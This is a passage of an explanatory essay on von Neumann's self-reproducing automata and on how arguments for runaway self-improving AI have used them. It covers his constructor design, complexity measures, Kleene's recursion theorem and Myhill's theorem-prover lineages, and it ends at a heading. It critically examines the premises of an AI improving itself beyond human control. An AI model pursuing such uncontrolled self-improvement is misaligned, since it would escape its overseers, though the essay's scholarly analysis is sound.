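# How arguments for runaway self-improving AI have used von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata

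## What did von Neumann prove about machines that build machines?

John von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the early electronic computers. In the late 1940s he began a theory of machines that build other machines. Its best-known result is a design for a machine that makes a working copy of itself. Writers who expect artificial intelligence to improve itself without limit have since cited this theory, and commentators have credited other such writers with building on it. But a machine could copy itself without improving, or improve without copying itself, which raises the question of what, if anything, a theory of copying adds to the case for runaway improvement.

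Von Neumann used "automaton" to mean a machine, physical or on paper, that follows fixed rules based on its state and inputs. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, so each gain can help with the next. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" once machines became better than people at designing machines and went on to design still better ones.

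Researchers still connect von Neumann's theory to self-improving AI. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask when a system that modifies itself can keep improving instead of stalling or decaying. They start from von Neumann's conjecture that automata above some critical size can build automata at least as complex as themselves. They propose a counterpart for large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, in which the model must be able to simulate its own operations and identify what to change. They make the modest claim that this is a structural analogy. Judging that claim, or any bolder use of the theory, requires some knowledge of what von Neumann showed.

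Von Neumann lectured on the theory several times, but his account of it survives mainly in three texts. The first is a lecture he gave at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The second is a set of five lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and the third is a long manuscript he began in the autumn of 1952 and dropped about a year later. After his death, Arthur Burks edited the Illinois lectures and the manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The recording of the lectures no longer exists and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages, so Burks had to reconstruct much of the text. He also reconstructed the passage on critical size that Zhang and colleagues quote, so its exact wording is not fully reliable.

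### The puzzle

Von Neumann started with an apparent obstacle to machines reproducing themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes. More generally, if automaton A builds automaton B, it seems that A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read that description and act on it. One would therefore expect each generation to be simpler than the last. In the later manuscript, he calculated that a machine filling n squares of a grid needs a written plan at least 2n + 12 squares long, which can't fit inside the machine.

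Living things, by contrast, produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated.

Von Neumann called the quantity in question "complication" and never defined it. He told his Illinois audience that the idea was vague and unscientific, and that he meant how involved an object's purposive operations are, "the potentiality to do things", rather than how involved the object itself is, so an intricate lump of metal that does nothing would have little complication.

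Alan Turing had solved a similar problem in the 1930s, when he showed that a single fixed computing machine can do the work of any other, even one twice its size, if it is given a description of that machine. Turing's machines only write marks on a tape, whereas von Neumann wanted a machine that could build other machines. He acknowledged Turing's influence, but *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* cautions that later authors have often overstated the similarity and so misunderstood his aim.

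### The construction

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating on a lake among an unlimited supply of parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, lists the kinds of part: switches and delays for computing, girders for structure, a muscle-like element that moves things, elements that cut and fuse connections, and a sensor that can tell one kind of part from another. About a dozen kinds are enough. The automaton catches parts as they bump into it, identifies them and joins the ones it needs. Its memory tape is a zigzag chain of girders, on which a side girder at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint for a zero.

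Von Neumann preferred to have a machine reproduce from a written description of itself rather than by inspecting and duplicating its own parts. In 1949 his reason was convenience. A description is a chain with a beginning and an end, whereas a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to track which ones you have already listed. By 1952 he had a better reason, which was that inspecting a working machine may set parts of it going and so change the machine as you copy it. A written description stays fixed while it is read. He also suspected that direct self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference, but he did not prove it, and the suspicion looks too strong. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) counts self-examination as a second workable route to self-reproduction, with early strands of RNA as a possible natural case.

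Write φ(X) for the chain of girders that describes an automaton X. The design then needs three pieces of machinery.

- The constructor, A. Give it φ(X) and it builds X out of the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes. Because it can do this for any X that the stock of parts allows, it is a universal constructor.
- The copier, B. Give it any description and it turns out two copies.
- The control, C, which switches A and B on in the right order, ties the products together and cuts them loose.

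None of these can reproduce on its own. A builds only what a description specifies, B copies only chains, and C does little more than operate switches and connect parts. Von Neumann then takes X to be the whole assembly, A+B+C, and attaches its description to it.

1. The process starts with (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C).
2. C switches on B, which makes two copies of the description: (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C).
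3. C switches on A, which uses up one copy to build a second machine: (A+B+C) + (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C).
4. C ties the remaining description to the new machine and releases the pair. There are now two separate things, (A+B+C) and (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C).

The second of these is exactly what the process started with. Burks points out in an editorial note that the parent ends up without its description, a minor flaw. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent keeps one and the process ends with two complete systems.

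φ(A+B+C) describes only the three pieces of machinery. It doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the copier duplicates it for the offspring without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, singles out the double use of the tape, as instructions to follow and as an object to duplicate, as the step that avoids the regress.

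Von Neumann made the point through the order of his definitions. He specified A and B before mentioning any particular X, and specified C in terms that hold for every X. He then substituted A+B+C for X, just as one may put any number into a formula that holds for all numbers. In his 1948 lecture, he made the same argument in terms of time, saying that the machine exists before anyone writes its description, and that attaching the description does not alter the machine.

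### An extra device, and changes that offspring inherit

So far the machine does nothing except reproduce. Von Neumann's next move was to add a further device D, which may be any automaton at all, and to write it into the description. (The 1948 lecture has different letters: there D stands for A+B+C together, and the extra device is F.) The result is that

(A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C+D) produces (A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D).

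From then on every generation builds the next one complete with D. In the first step, however, a parent without D builds a child that has it. A machine has built something that contains more than it does, which the puzzle seemed to rule out. The addition came from the description. Von Neumann explained in 1948 that a fixed constructor can make things larger and more complex than itself because somebody gives it correspondingly larger instructions. The construction shows that a machine can build a more complex one, but it doesn't supply the plans.

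New plans can come from mutation, which von Neumann defined as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. A change in the working A, B or C will usually stop the machine from making a complete copy of itself. For example, C may fail to switch on B at the right moment. If the change is in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the machine builds an altered child that is sterile. If it is in the part that covers D, the child has a device D′ where its parent had D, and its reproductive machinery is intact. Its own description also specifies D′, so the mutation is heritable and the child's descendants will have D′ too.

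Von Neumann did not list the remaining case, in which the working D changes but the description does not. His construction shows that offspring would not inherit such a change, because A builds them from the description and not from the parent. An automaton that improved its own D would still produce offspring with the old D, unless something also wrote the improvement into the description.

Von Neumann counted heredity of this kind as part of self-reproduction. Growing crystals copy themselves on any naive definition, so to exclude them he required that a self-reproducing system also be able to undergo inheritable mutations. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, recounts that Burks proposed a different test in 1970, asking for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose computer. Three years later Herman met that test with a trivial system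 that spread like a crystal, included a universal computer, and ran on cells simpler than von Neumann's. A simple system can therefore copy itself, and even contain a general-purpose computer, if its parts are chosen to suit. Unlike a crystal, the A+B+C+D design allows D to vary enormously while the machinery for passing it on stays the same.

D′ is different from D. Nothing in the construction makes it better, and nothing in the machine compares the two.

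### What the model leaves out

Von Neumann's design deliberately takes its elementary parts as given. He told his Illinois audience that this throws "half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half, because it leaves out how real matter comes to form such parts. The choice of parts also determines how hard the problem is. Parts that are too large already do what the theory is meant to explain, while making them too small turns the problem into chemistry. He could offer only common sense as a guide to choosing parts of the right size.

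The model also leaves out energy. According to Burks's notes in the 1966 volume, von Neumann meant to ignore fuel at first and perhaps add a battery to the list of parts later. Burks considered the floating-parts model suitable for modelling control, organisation and programming, but not for studying the physical, chemical or biological side of reproduction. The lake in the model never runs out of parts. According to the later manuscript, the area around the machine must also be free of other active automata, or the copying may go wrong unpredictably.

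*From Idea to Reality* notes that the machine also lacks any system for self-maintenance, which would leave it very exposed to damage. When the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked at the Hixon Symposium about computers that could mend themselves after an air raid, von Neumann replied that one could certainly design machines that repair themselves under suitable conditions. He blamed the difficulty at the time on industrial materials, which lack living tissue's tendency to restore itself. But A, B and C contain no repair function. The theory also does not cover the origin of the first machine and its description, which somebody has to design.

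Two other omissions matter more for the later debate about AI. The basic machine does not learn. Apart from accidents, nothing that happens to it changes what it passes on. The theory also has no measure of intelligence. "Complication" might have developed into one, but von Neumann left it undefined, and he held that calling an automaton good or bad is meaningless without specifying the environment it has to work in. D could be a computer, even one that designs other computers, but the argument holds equally well if D does nothing useful.

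### The five questions

The manuscript of 1952–53 opens with five questions, and they are the best guide to what von Neumann thought he could establish.

| Question | What it asks | His position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Logical universality | Can a single automaton carry out every logical operation that finite means allow? | Yes; Turing had already answered it |
| (B) Constructibility | Can one automaton build another, and what range of automata can a single one build? | Promised an affirmative answer |
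| (C) Construction universality | Can a single automaton build every other automaton? | Promised an affirmative answer |
| (D) Self-reproduction | Can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and do other work besides? | Promised an affirmative answer |
| (E) Evolution | Can construction progress from simpler to more complicated automata, and from less to more efficient ones? | Needs a clearer formulation, above all of "efficiency" |

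The promise on (B), (C) and (D) needed a firmer basis than the lectures provided. In a footnote to *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann asked readers to treat the 1948 text as only a general outline, and the floating-parts model never had a complete set of rules. The manuscript therefore replaced the lake with an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. Every cell changes by the same fixed rule, based on its own state and the states of its four neighbours. Von Neumann left the design unfinished, Burks worked out the rest for the 1966 book, and a slightly simplified version first ran on a computer in 1995.

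With Burks's additions, the three answers hold, but only as existence results. There is an automaton that can build any automaton of the given kind from its description, provided the one it builds can stay idle until a starting signal arrives, and there is an automaton that can build itself. Von Neumann said he could not show that his constructions were the best possible or his assumptions the weakest possible, so he did not prove how small a self-reproducing automaton can be or where any threshold of complexity lies.

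Question (E) is the one that bears on improvement, and the manuscript has about half a page on it. Von Neumann hoped to answer it "to some extent". His first suggestion was that a machine could include devices that rewrite its description in response to its experience, which would change what its offspring inherit. He saw no difficulty in adding such devices and called this a step in the right direction, but said it would need considerable further analysis before it became really relevant. His second was that self-reproducing machines would get in each other's way, and that these conflicts might produce something like natural selection, under conditions that could be complicated and deserved study. He promised more on the first point, but Burks reports that von Neumann never returned to the topic.

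Some historians of the subject give him more credit than this. *From Idea to Reality* credits him with showing how mutations to the tape could increase complexity. That is fair if it means he showed that a more complicated D′ can appear and persist without breaking the machinery of reproduction. He did not show that mutations would tend to increase complexity, or that anything would favour the ones that did. McMullin argues that von Neumann's real problem was always the open-ended growth of complexity, with self-copying as one part of a solution, and adds that self-reproduction is necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection. If McMullin is right, (E) was the goal and the proofs concern the preliminaries. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) revisits all five questions with its own toy model, but concedes that it can add little to what von Neumann wrote about evolution.

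In a March 1955 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, von Neumann (1955) called his work on self-reproduction "very incomplete". He wrote that it amounted to describing an automaton that can reproduce itself, and he doubted that the methods would surprise a geneticist much.

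## What did von Neumann say about an "explosive" growth of complexity?

The passage that later writers quote comes from the last of von Neumann's Illinois lectures, in December 1949, and is older than the half-page on evolution. In it, he suggested that machines above a certain size could build ever more capable machines in a process that "can become explosive". He had made a similar point in milder words at the Hixon Symposium fifteen months earlier, and that is the version he published.

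### Two obvious and opposite beliefs

Von Neumann told his Illinois audience that anyone can, within a minute, get into a state of mind in which a certain statement about things that make other things seems obvious, or into one in which its negation does.

One state of mind that von Neumann described comes from looking at living things. Organisms make organisms like themselves, which is presumably why there are so many of them. By any reasonable theory of probability, he said, it is a miracle that such complicated objects exist at all. Only self-reproduction mitigates the miracle, because if an accident ever produces one such object, that one will produce many. Over long periods, organisms also give rise to descendants more complex than themselves. Today's species descend from ancestors so simple that he found it inconceivable that those ancestors contained any description of their descendants.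 He considered that a human gene may need to carry only a few cues because it acts inside another human being, but this doesn't explain evolution as a whole, which began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings.

The other state of mind comes from machine tools, where complication seems to decrease at each step from maker to product. Von Neumann called this "degenerative".

Von Neumann did not think biology could settle the question, because too little was known about how organisms work. He turned to automata, which people understand completely because they designed them. If even one automaton can build another as complex as itself, then it is not a general law that machines can only build things simpler than themselves. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) places self-replication at the boundary between the degeneration of complexity and its growth, which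 makes it a natural test case.

Von Neumann also inferred that there is a minimum level of complication below which automata can only produce others less complicated than themselves. A single self-reproducing machine doesn't prove this, because it only shows that some large automaton can produce one as complicated as itself. He offered no separate proof for small automata.

He did say that the conclusion was in harmony with results in formal logic, and in an earlier lecture he had credited one of them to the logician Kurt Gödel. Burks could not identify the theorem and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel guessed that von Neumann meant the result that no language can define truth for its own sentences. It follows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself. Gödel added that this implies nothing about the number of symbols needed, and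 that the description of the mechanism might well be the longer one. He thought the universal Turing machine was a clearer illustration, since no procedure can predict everything it will do and a complete account of its behaviour would therefore be infinite. All of this concerns how hard complicated machines are to describe, which is at best an analogy for what they can build.

### The two wordings

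Von Neumann discussed the growth of complexity at the very end of his 1948 lecture, after describing the self-reproducing machine. He called his results "very crude steps" and said they illustrate that complication at its lower levels is "probably degenerative". Above a certain minimum level, he said, this degeneration "ceases to be universal", and automata that can reproduce themselves, "or even construct higher entities", become possible. Complication can then become "self-supporting and even increasing". He gave no figure for the minimum there and did not mention an explosion.

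In 1949 von Neumann gave his audience this conclusion before describing the machine, and he stated it more strongly. He said that the process of synthesis, in which automata build other automata, is degenerative below a critical size. Above that size the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He said each automaton would then produce others that are more complex "and of higher potentialities than itself".

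Von Neumann probably did say "explosive". Burks printed the sentence as von Neumann's own and tried to keep his phrasing where he could, though he warned that even these parts of the text are heavily edited. Burks also reprinted, word for word, the list of topics von Neumann planned to cover in each lecture. For the fifth lecture, the list includes the intuitive concept of complication, a "surmise of its degenerative character", the difficulties with that idea, the self-reproducing machine and a comparison with genetics. It has no entry for a critical size or explosive growth, though he may have added both as he spoke. The Hixon text, published more than a year after the Illinois lectures, includes the minimum level but not explosive growth.

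### The conditions around the word

"If properly arranged" means that growth in complexity above the critical size is possible but depends on design. A large factory, for example, can go on making simple things forever. Comparing this critical size to that of a nuclear chain reaction would therefore be misleading. Von Neumann knew chain reactions well from his work on the atomic bomb, but he didn't make the comparison in the lecture.

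Von Neumann guessed that the minimum number of parts was "in the millions", assuming one or two dozen kinds of part with simple properties. He admitted he had no good estimate, but expected somebody to produce one before long, with much labour. He also said the number depends on how one defines the parts, which turned out to be a serious problem. His later design on a grid needs about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape, according to *From Idea to Reality*. That is well under a million, but each cell is a small automaton with 29 possible states rather than a simple part like a girder or a switch, so the figure neither confirms nor refutes his guess.

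The number can also be very small. McMullin quotes Burks's 1970 example of a grid on which any cell in state one puts its neighbours into state one. Each such cell reproduces itself, so the smallest self-reproducing automaton on that grid has one part. A count of parts therefore gives no interesting threshold until somebody rules out trivial copying, which has proved hard. Herman's system had already passed Burks's own test, although its copying was trivial. In 1984 Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, proposed another test, under which a machine must both copy a description and separately decode it, as von Neumann's does. McMullin objects that Langton's own example, a small loop that spreads across a grid, passes this test and still looks trivial.

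In the passage, von Neumann used "explosive" to mean only that each automaton produces more complex ones, which could happen slowly. The word doesn't refer to the number of automata either. In the later manuscript, he considered a parent that keeps building offspring that do the same. He expected that suitable arithmetical rules could keep them all from colliding, but put off the details. Such a population would multiply even if every member were exactly as complicated as the first.

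In the paragraph right after "explosive", von Neumann said that none of this can leave "the realm of vague statement" until somebody defines complication correctly. He added that nobody could do that before studying some critical examples in detail, just as physicists had discussed simple mechanical and thermal systems long before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy. The self-reproducing machine was supposed to be one of those examples. He was using it to look for the definition he needed to state the claim about explosive growth precisely. Three years later, in the manuscript, he still lacked such quantitative concepts and expected them to follow the pattern of thermodynamics.

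### What would count as more complicated?

Von Neumann preferred to judge complication by what an automaton can do, but he said that something like his conclusion should hold even by "the crudest possible standard", the number of parts. The two measures can give different results, since welding spare girders to a machine adds parts but no new abilities.

A third way to measure complexity comes from work by Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin in the 1960s. Roughly, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that specifies it completely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on this work and proposes to quantify the threshold as the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton. This gives the threshold a definite meaning, at least once one has fixed the parts and excluded trivial copying. But it is a threshold for self-reproduction, and von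 Neumann made a further claim in his sentence about explosive growth.

Description length is a poor measure for that further claim. Suppose that the machines follow fixed rules and that nothing random or new reaches them from outside. We can then specify a tenth-generation descendant by specifying the ancestor and its surroundings and adding "run this for ten generations". The descendant may have far more parts, but by this measure it can hardly be more complex than the ancestor and surroundings it came from. Any large gain must come from random changes or from new information in the environment. Random changes easily raise description length, since a scrambled device usually takes longer to specify than an orderly one. But the scrambled device may do nothing, in which case it wouldn't count as more complex under von Neumann's preferred notion.

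"More complex" could mean more capable, larger or harder to specify, and a process that increases complexity in one sense may not increase it in the others. Anyone who uses the passage to argue about intelligence needs the first meaning, the one nobody has managed to define.

### A small example

Suppose the extra device D is a counter, built as a row of identical stages. Each stage doubles the range, so four stages count from 0 to 15. Von Neumann suggested that the description should at first list the steps for building a machine, in order. Suppose one step is "add a counting stage", with a number on the chain giving the number of repetitions. The number is written in binary on three joints, where a side girder is a one and a bare joint is a zero. (This code is invented for illustration.) For four stages, the joints read 100.

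Now a stray girder sticks to the last of these joints, and the number becomes 101, or five. The parent's own counter still has four stages, but its description specifies a longer counter, D′. The next reproduction is

(A+B+C+D) + φ(A+B+C+D′) → (A+B+C+D′) + φ(A+B+C+D′).

In the lecture notes on evolutionary systems *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) writes out this transitional step, which von Neumann left implicit. The child has five stages and can count to 31. Its constructor, copier and control are unharmed, so its own children will have five stages too.

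The child has more parts than its parent and can count further, which makes it more capable if counting further is useful. But the parent already carried a plan for the fifth stage, and von Neumann granted in the lecture that, on any reasonable view, the description of a thing is as complex as the thing itself. Counting the description as part of the parent therefore removes much of the gain in complexity, and what was new came from the stray girder.

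One improvement implies little about the long run. From 101, a change at a single joint gives one, four or seven stages. From 111, which is seven stages, it gives three, five or six, all of which are losses. If mutations are equally likely at each of the three joints, and the length of the counter does not affect how many offspring a machine leaves, the descendants will eventually spread evenly over every length from zero to seven. Their average will be three and a half stages, slightly fewer than the founder had.

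Getting beyond seven stages requires a longer chain. Von Neumann's design allows this, because his copier can handle a chain of any length. But he defined a mutation as a random change to one element, and he did not discuss how such changes could add a new stretch of useful instructions.

### Three claims of different strength

Readers of the passage can easily run together three claims that have very different support.

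Von Neumann's construction shows that a machine can reproduce without loss of complication. This is the only one of the three claims that doesn't require a definition of complication, because an identical parent and child are equally complicated by any measure.

*A machine can have offspring more complex than itself.* This also holds, given some measure of complexity that ranks D′ above D. The result is modest because it doesn't explain where the better description comes from. That was the harder half of the puzzle about living things, whose remote ancestors contained no descriptions of their descendants. Mutation is the obvious source, but von Neumann observed in the same lecture that a random mutation is most probably lethal.

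The word "explosive" refers to von Neumann's conjecture that a line of machines can go on getting more complex. One increase in complexity does not guarantee another, as the counter shows. He gave no rate and no reason why the increases should continue, and the printed lecture discusses mutation but never mentions selection. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) notes that von Neumann considered a system with the potential for an evolutionary increase in complexity, but did not address where the drive for one would come from.

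Von Neumann's 1948 wording is closer to what he had shown. He had one exception to degeneration, which is enough to say that it "ceases to be universal," but "explosive" growth would require an unbroken series of exceptions.

### Was copying the real problem?

The gap matters less if von Neumann only wanted to show that machines can copy themselves. But McMullin thinks von Neumann's real problem was the open-ended growth of complexity. He calls self-reproduction "Burks' problem" because it dominates Burks' presentation of the work.

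McMullin also says that solving von Neumann's problem would mean exhibiting a class of constructing machines that spans a wide range of complexity, in which mutations link every machine to the rest, through many intermediate steps if necessary. Every machine in the class should also be able to reproduce. Von Neumann's design comes close to this. If A, B and C stay fixed and D can be anything, the result is a family of self-reproducing machines with no upper limit on size. Because the changes affect only the part of the description that covers D, a lineage can move from one member of the family to another without passing through a machine that cannot reproduce. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, saw the same advantage in 1979, noting that evolution can extend the genetic instructions without redesigning the basic machinery.

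This is a real achievement, and on McMullin's reading a bigger one than copying. But it is a claim about which routes exist, not about whether descendants will follow them. The eight counters in the example above also form a linked family, but their descendants drift around it without making progress. McMullin seems to accept this, since he lists the evolutionary growth of complexity among the questions for future work. He also leaves open whether von Neumann's solution is the only one or the simplest. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp go further and write that significant questions remain about the specific benefits of reproducing from a description in this way.

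McMullin's reading is convincing as an account of the 1949 lecture. Von Neumann began with the conflict between growth and degeneration, and introduced self-reproduction as a way to ease it. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* likewise treats the evolutionary growth of complexity as the second part of von Neumann's problem, and credits McMullin with making it explicit.

The manuscript of 1952–53 supports him less clearly. In his favour, question (E), on evolution, comes last and combines the two questions before it. Von Neumann gave a whole section a heading that places it between self-reproduction and evolution, and described its contents as tending towards (E). He also introduced self-reproduction through the old objection that a builder must be more complex than what it builds, and credited the copying of the description with overcoming it. Against him, von Neumann promised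 rigorous treatment only for questions (A) to (D), although a later sentence loosely promises constructions for all five. Nearly all the detailed work goes into making a machine that builds and copies. Neither the critical size nor explosive growth comes up again in his sections on self-reproduction and evolution. When he described the work in the 1955 letter to Lederberg, he mentioned only an automaton that reproduces itself.

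Some versions of the reading go too far. Rocha writes that, in the Illinois lectures, von Neumann called self-replication trivial and clearly stated that his scheme was not the simplest way to achieve it. Neither statement appears in the printed fifth lecture. Von Neumann did say that crystals reproduce on a naive definition, but he recommended working from a description because it was "easier" than copying a machine directly. *From Idea to Reality* argues that he had a different goal, and saw both self-reproduction and evolution as ways to get complex machines that could solve practical problems. The page it cites includes the question of whether automata can do further tasks and become more efficient, which fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it.

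McMullin is probably right that von Neumann aimed to explain how complexity can grow. But if so, von Neumann left his main problem unsolved, and his sentence about explosive growth describes the answer he hoped to find.

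## What must be added to self-reproduction to reach runaway improvement?

Even if von Neumann was right about explosive growth, complexity is not intelligence, and copying by itself only gives more machines of the same kind. Getting from his theory to an AI that improves itself beyond human control takes an argument with at least five premises:

1. Machines can copy themselves.
2. A machine's offspring can exceed it in some ability.
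3. Offspring exceed their parents in the ability to design machines.
4. The gains from one generation to the next do not shrink too fast.
5. Time, materials and testing do not stop the process.

"Offspring" here includes a new version of a program that replaces the old one, as well as a separate machine.

Von Neumann's theory proves premise 1 on paper. It supplies about half of premise 2, because it shows that a machine can have a more capable child but gives no reason to expect one. It does not address premises 3 and 4, and it assumes most of what premise 5 asserts. A 1980 NASA study of factories that could reproduce themselves on the Moon came to a similar view. In the chapter *Theoretical Background*, the study team asked whether anyone could prove that a line of machines will become successively better, for instance more efficient or able to do more things. They judged that von Neumann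 had left this question "largely untouched".

### How much copying does the argument need?

Von Neumann's tape answers a common objection to premise 1, that a self-copying machine would need an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. A variant of the objection is that a machine inspecting itself could seemingly never inspect the organ it inspects with. The NASA team replied that a machine could have several such organs and share the work among them. The computer scientist John Case gives another answer on his web page *Machine Self-Reference*. He pictures a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its own program onto a board. Because the copy is outside the robot, the robot can have a complete description of itself without containing one.

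A more serious problem is that the proof exists only on paper. Smith (1976), in *Introduction to and Survey of Cellular Automata or Polyautomata Theory*, wrote that it still takes a "leap of faith" to conclude that a general-purpose computer can physically reproduce itself, although he thought the leap was small. Von Neumann's machine has an endless supply of ready-made hardware around it, whereas a real one would need organs to find raw materials and turn them into parts. It would also have to make every kind of part it contains, including the parts of the equipment that makes parts. Michael Arbib, another early automata theorist, called this the "fixed point problem of components", according to *More Recent Developments*, a history of later work on the subject.

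Self-reproduction is much easier for software, because a program's surroundings already include a working computer. Zhang and colleagues point out that copying a file is not strictly self-reproduction, since the operating system does the copying. That's true, but if each version of an AI designed a much better one, it would hardly matter for runaway improvement whether the AI or a data centre made the copies.

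The argument needs premise 1 least, although von Neumann proved it more thoroughly than the other premises. The conclusion could hold even if premise 1 were false, because a machine could keep rewriting itself, or build a single, different successor and then shut down, without ever making a copy. Copying does help, because it can put more designers to work at once.

### Programs that know their own text

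Premise 2 has better support than von Neumann gave it, from a theorem older than his lectures. The American logician Stephen Kleene published this theorem, known as the recursion theorem, in 1938. The lecture notes *self reference* state roughly that, for any program A that takes a pair of inputs, there is a program R that, on any input w, does exactly what A does on the pair (R, w). This means a programmer can write any program as though it had access to its own text.

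The proof takes only a few lines.

- For any program p, write s(p) for the program that takes an input w and runs p on the pair (p, w).
- Let B be the program that takes a pair (p, w), works out the text of s(p), and runs A on the pair (s(p), w).
- Let R be s(B). On input w, R runs B on (B, w). B then works out s(B), which is R, and runs A on (R, w).

B is used twice, once as a program to run and once as text to work on. Von Neumann's tape is used in the same two ways, and *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* treats the two techniques as identical.

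If A only prints the first item of its pair, R prints its own text. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives a self-reproducing machine from the theorem in this way. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that Kleene had essentially constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer to run it on.

Kleene's theorem provides the self-description that a self-reproducing automaton needs, but von Neumann's work explains how the automaton builds its copy. Zhang and colleagues therefore move a little too quickly when they write that the existence of self-reproducing automata follows directly from Kleene's theorem. A program that prints itself stops once it has produced inert text, whereas a constructed machine is as active as its parent and starts constructing in turn. A constructor must also consist of the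 same sort of parts that it handles and be among the things it can build, which *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* calls "by no means trivial".

A can do anything with the text of R, including changing it before using it, and this is the important point for premise 2.

### A line of ever better theorem provers

The logician John Myhill used this freedom in *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964). He treated machines abstractly, as things that can build other machines from descriptions, and left out the girders and grids. He showed that there can be a line of machines in which each builds the next and proves more theorems than its parent.

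Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives one way to construct such a line. It says that a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, provided a program can list the axioms. The founder, M₀, prints out everything that follows from some such set of true axioms. It builds M₁, which has the same axioms plus the statement that M₀'s axioms are consistent. M₁ can therefore prove everything M₀ can, and at least one thing M₀ can't. M₁ then builds M₂, which adds the statement that M₁'s axioms are consistent, and so on without end. Because the founder's axioms are true, every axiom its descendants add is also true.

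Each machine carries its generation number and a general rule for writing the next axiom. It passes on the rule unchanged and raises the number by one, so nobody has to write out the infinitely many new axioms beforehand.

This is the best support for premise 2. It supplies the unbroken series of increases needed for what von Neumann called "explosive." The series doesn't depend on lucky mutations, and "more capable" has an exact meaning.

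The improvement is narrow, though. Every machine in the line uses the same rule to make its successor, so the thousandth is no better at designing machines than the first. One could also write a single program, hardly longer than the first machine's, that simulates the whole line and prints every theorem that any member will ever prove. That program could have been built at the start, without making any descendants.

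However, besides proving a few exotic new theorems, a later machine could reach some old results far sooner than the founder. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding an axiom of this kind can shorten the proofs of theorems that the old axioms already covered, in some cases by a factor larger than any computable function would allow.

*Sexually Reproducing Cellular Automata* (Vitanyi, 1973) sums up the field as the study of automata that build others from their own genetic material, "possibly with computed minor variants". The change from one of these theorem provers to the next could also fairly be called minor.

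Case took Myhill's approach further in the early 1970s by studying machines that build distorted copies of themselves. According to the computer scientist Moshe Sipper's summary in *Artificial Self-Replication*, a line of such machines may end in a sterile descendant, enter a fixed cycle of designs after some delay, or go on forever without settling into a cycle. The theorem provers never settle into a cycle, since each one proves something that no earlier one could. A closed line has to avoid cycles to keep improving, but that isn't enough, because a line of machines that only add a digit to their serial number also avoids them.

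Case also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every founder whose line never dies out, whether its descendants will end up in a cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is also undecidable in general. These results rule out a method that works for every machine, but it is still possible to prove that a particular line will improve, as Myhill did.

Case introduced the operator recursion theorem, an infinite version of Kleene's theorem, to handle whole lines of machines at once. Kleene's theorem lets one program use its own text, and Case's extends this to an infinite list of programs, all generated by one rule, in which each program can use the text of every other. A machine could thus base its behaviour on the designs of its remote descendants. Sipper notes later uses of the theorem in complexity theory and the theory of machine learning.

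### Passing on acquired improvements

In the line of theorem provers, each machine works out its child's design from a stored description. If a machine improved one of its working parts, its child would not inherit the improvement. Von Neumann's basic design has the same limitation.

Richard Laing described a way round it in a series of papers in the 1970s. His imaginary machines are chains of simple, molecule-like parts that slide along one another. A part can be active or passive, and an active part can read the passive part it is touching, change it, or move on to the next. To reproduce, the machine first uses a wired-in routine to build a partly independent analyser. The analyser travels over the whole machine and reports each component and its position. The machine then builds its duplicate from the report, so it needs no stored description. Von Neumann had worried that inspecting a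 working machine would set parts of it going. *Theoretical Background* mentions one remedy, having the inspected machine go passive on a signal.

A machine that reproduces in this way passes on the changes it has acquired. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, and *More Recent Developments* credits Laing with showing that a simple automaton is capable of it. The NASA team added that a machine with both a stored description and a fresh one can compare them to find where they differ. It can then build a duplicate from each and run the two side by side to see which behaves better.

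This fills a gap in premise 2, because improvements no longer have to begin as accidents to the tape. But damage is also an acquired characteristic. If the description made by inspection differs from the stored one, the machine may have improved or worn out since the stored one was written. To keep improvements and repair damage, the machine needs a way to tell them apart, which inspection alone doesn't provide.

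A program can skip the inspection and edit its own text. *More Recent Developments* discusses a 1991 paper by J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta d'A. Belin, who considered artificial organisms that speed up their own evolution by deliberately modifying their genetic material. To do that well, an organism would have to know which modifications are worth making, which brings in premise 3.

### Could a machine build one of a higher class?

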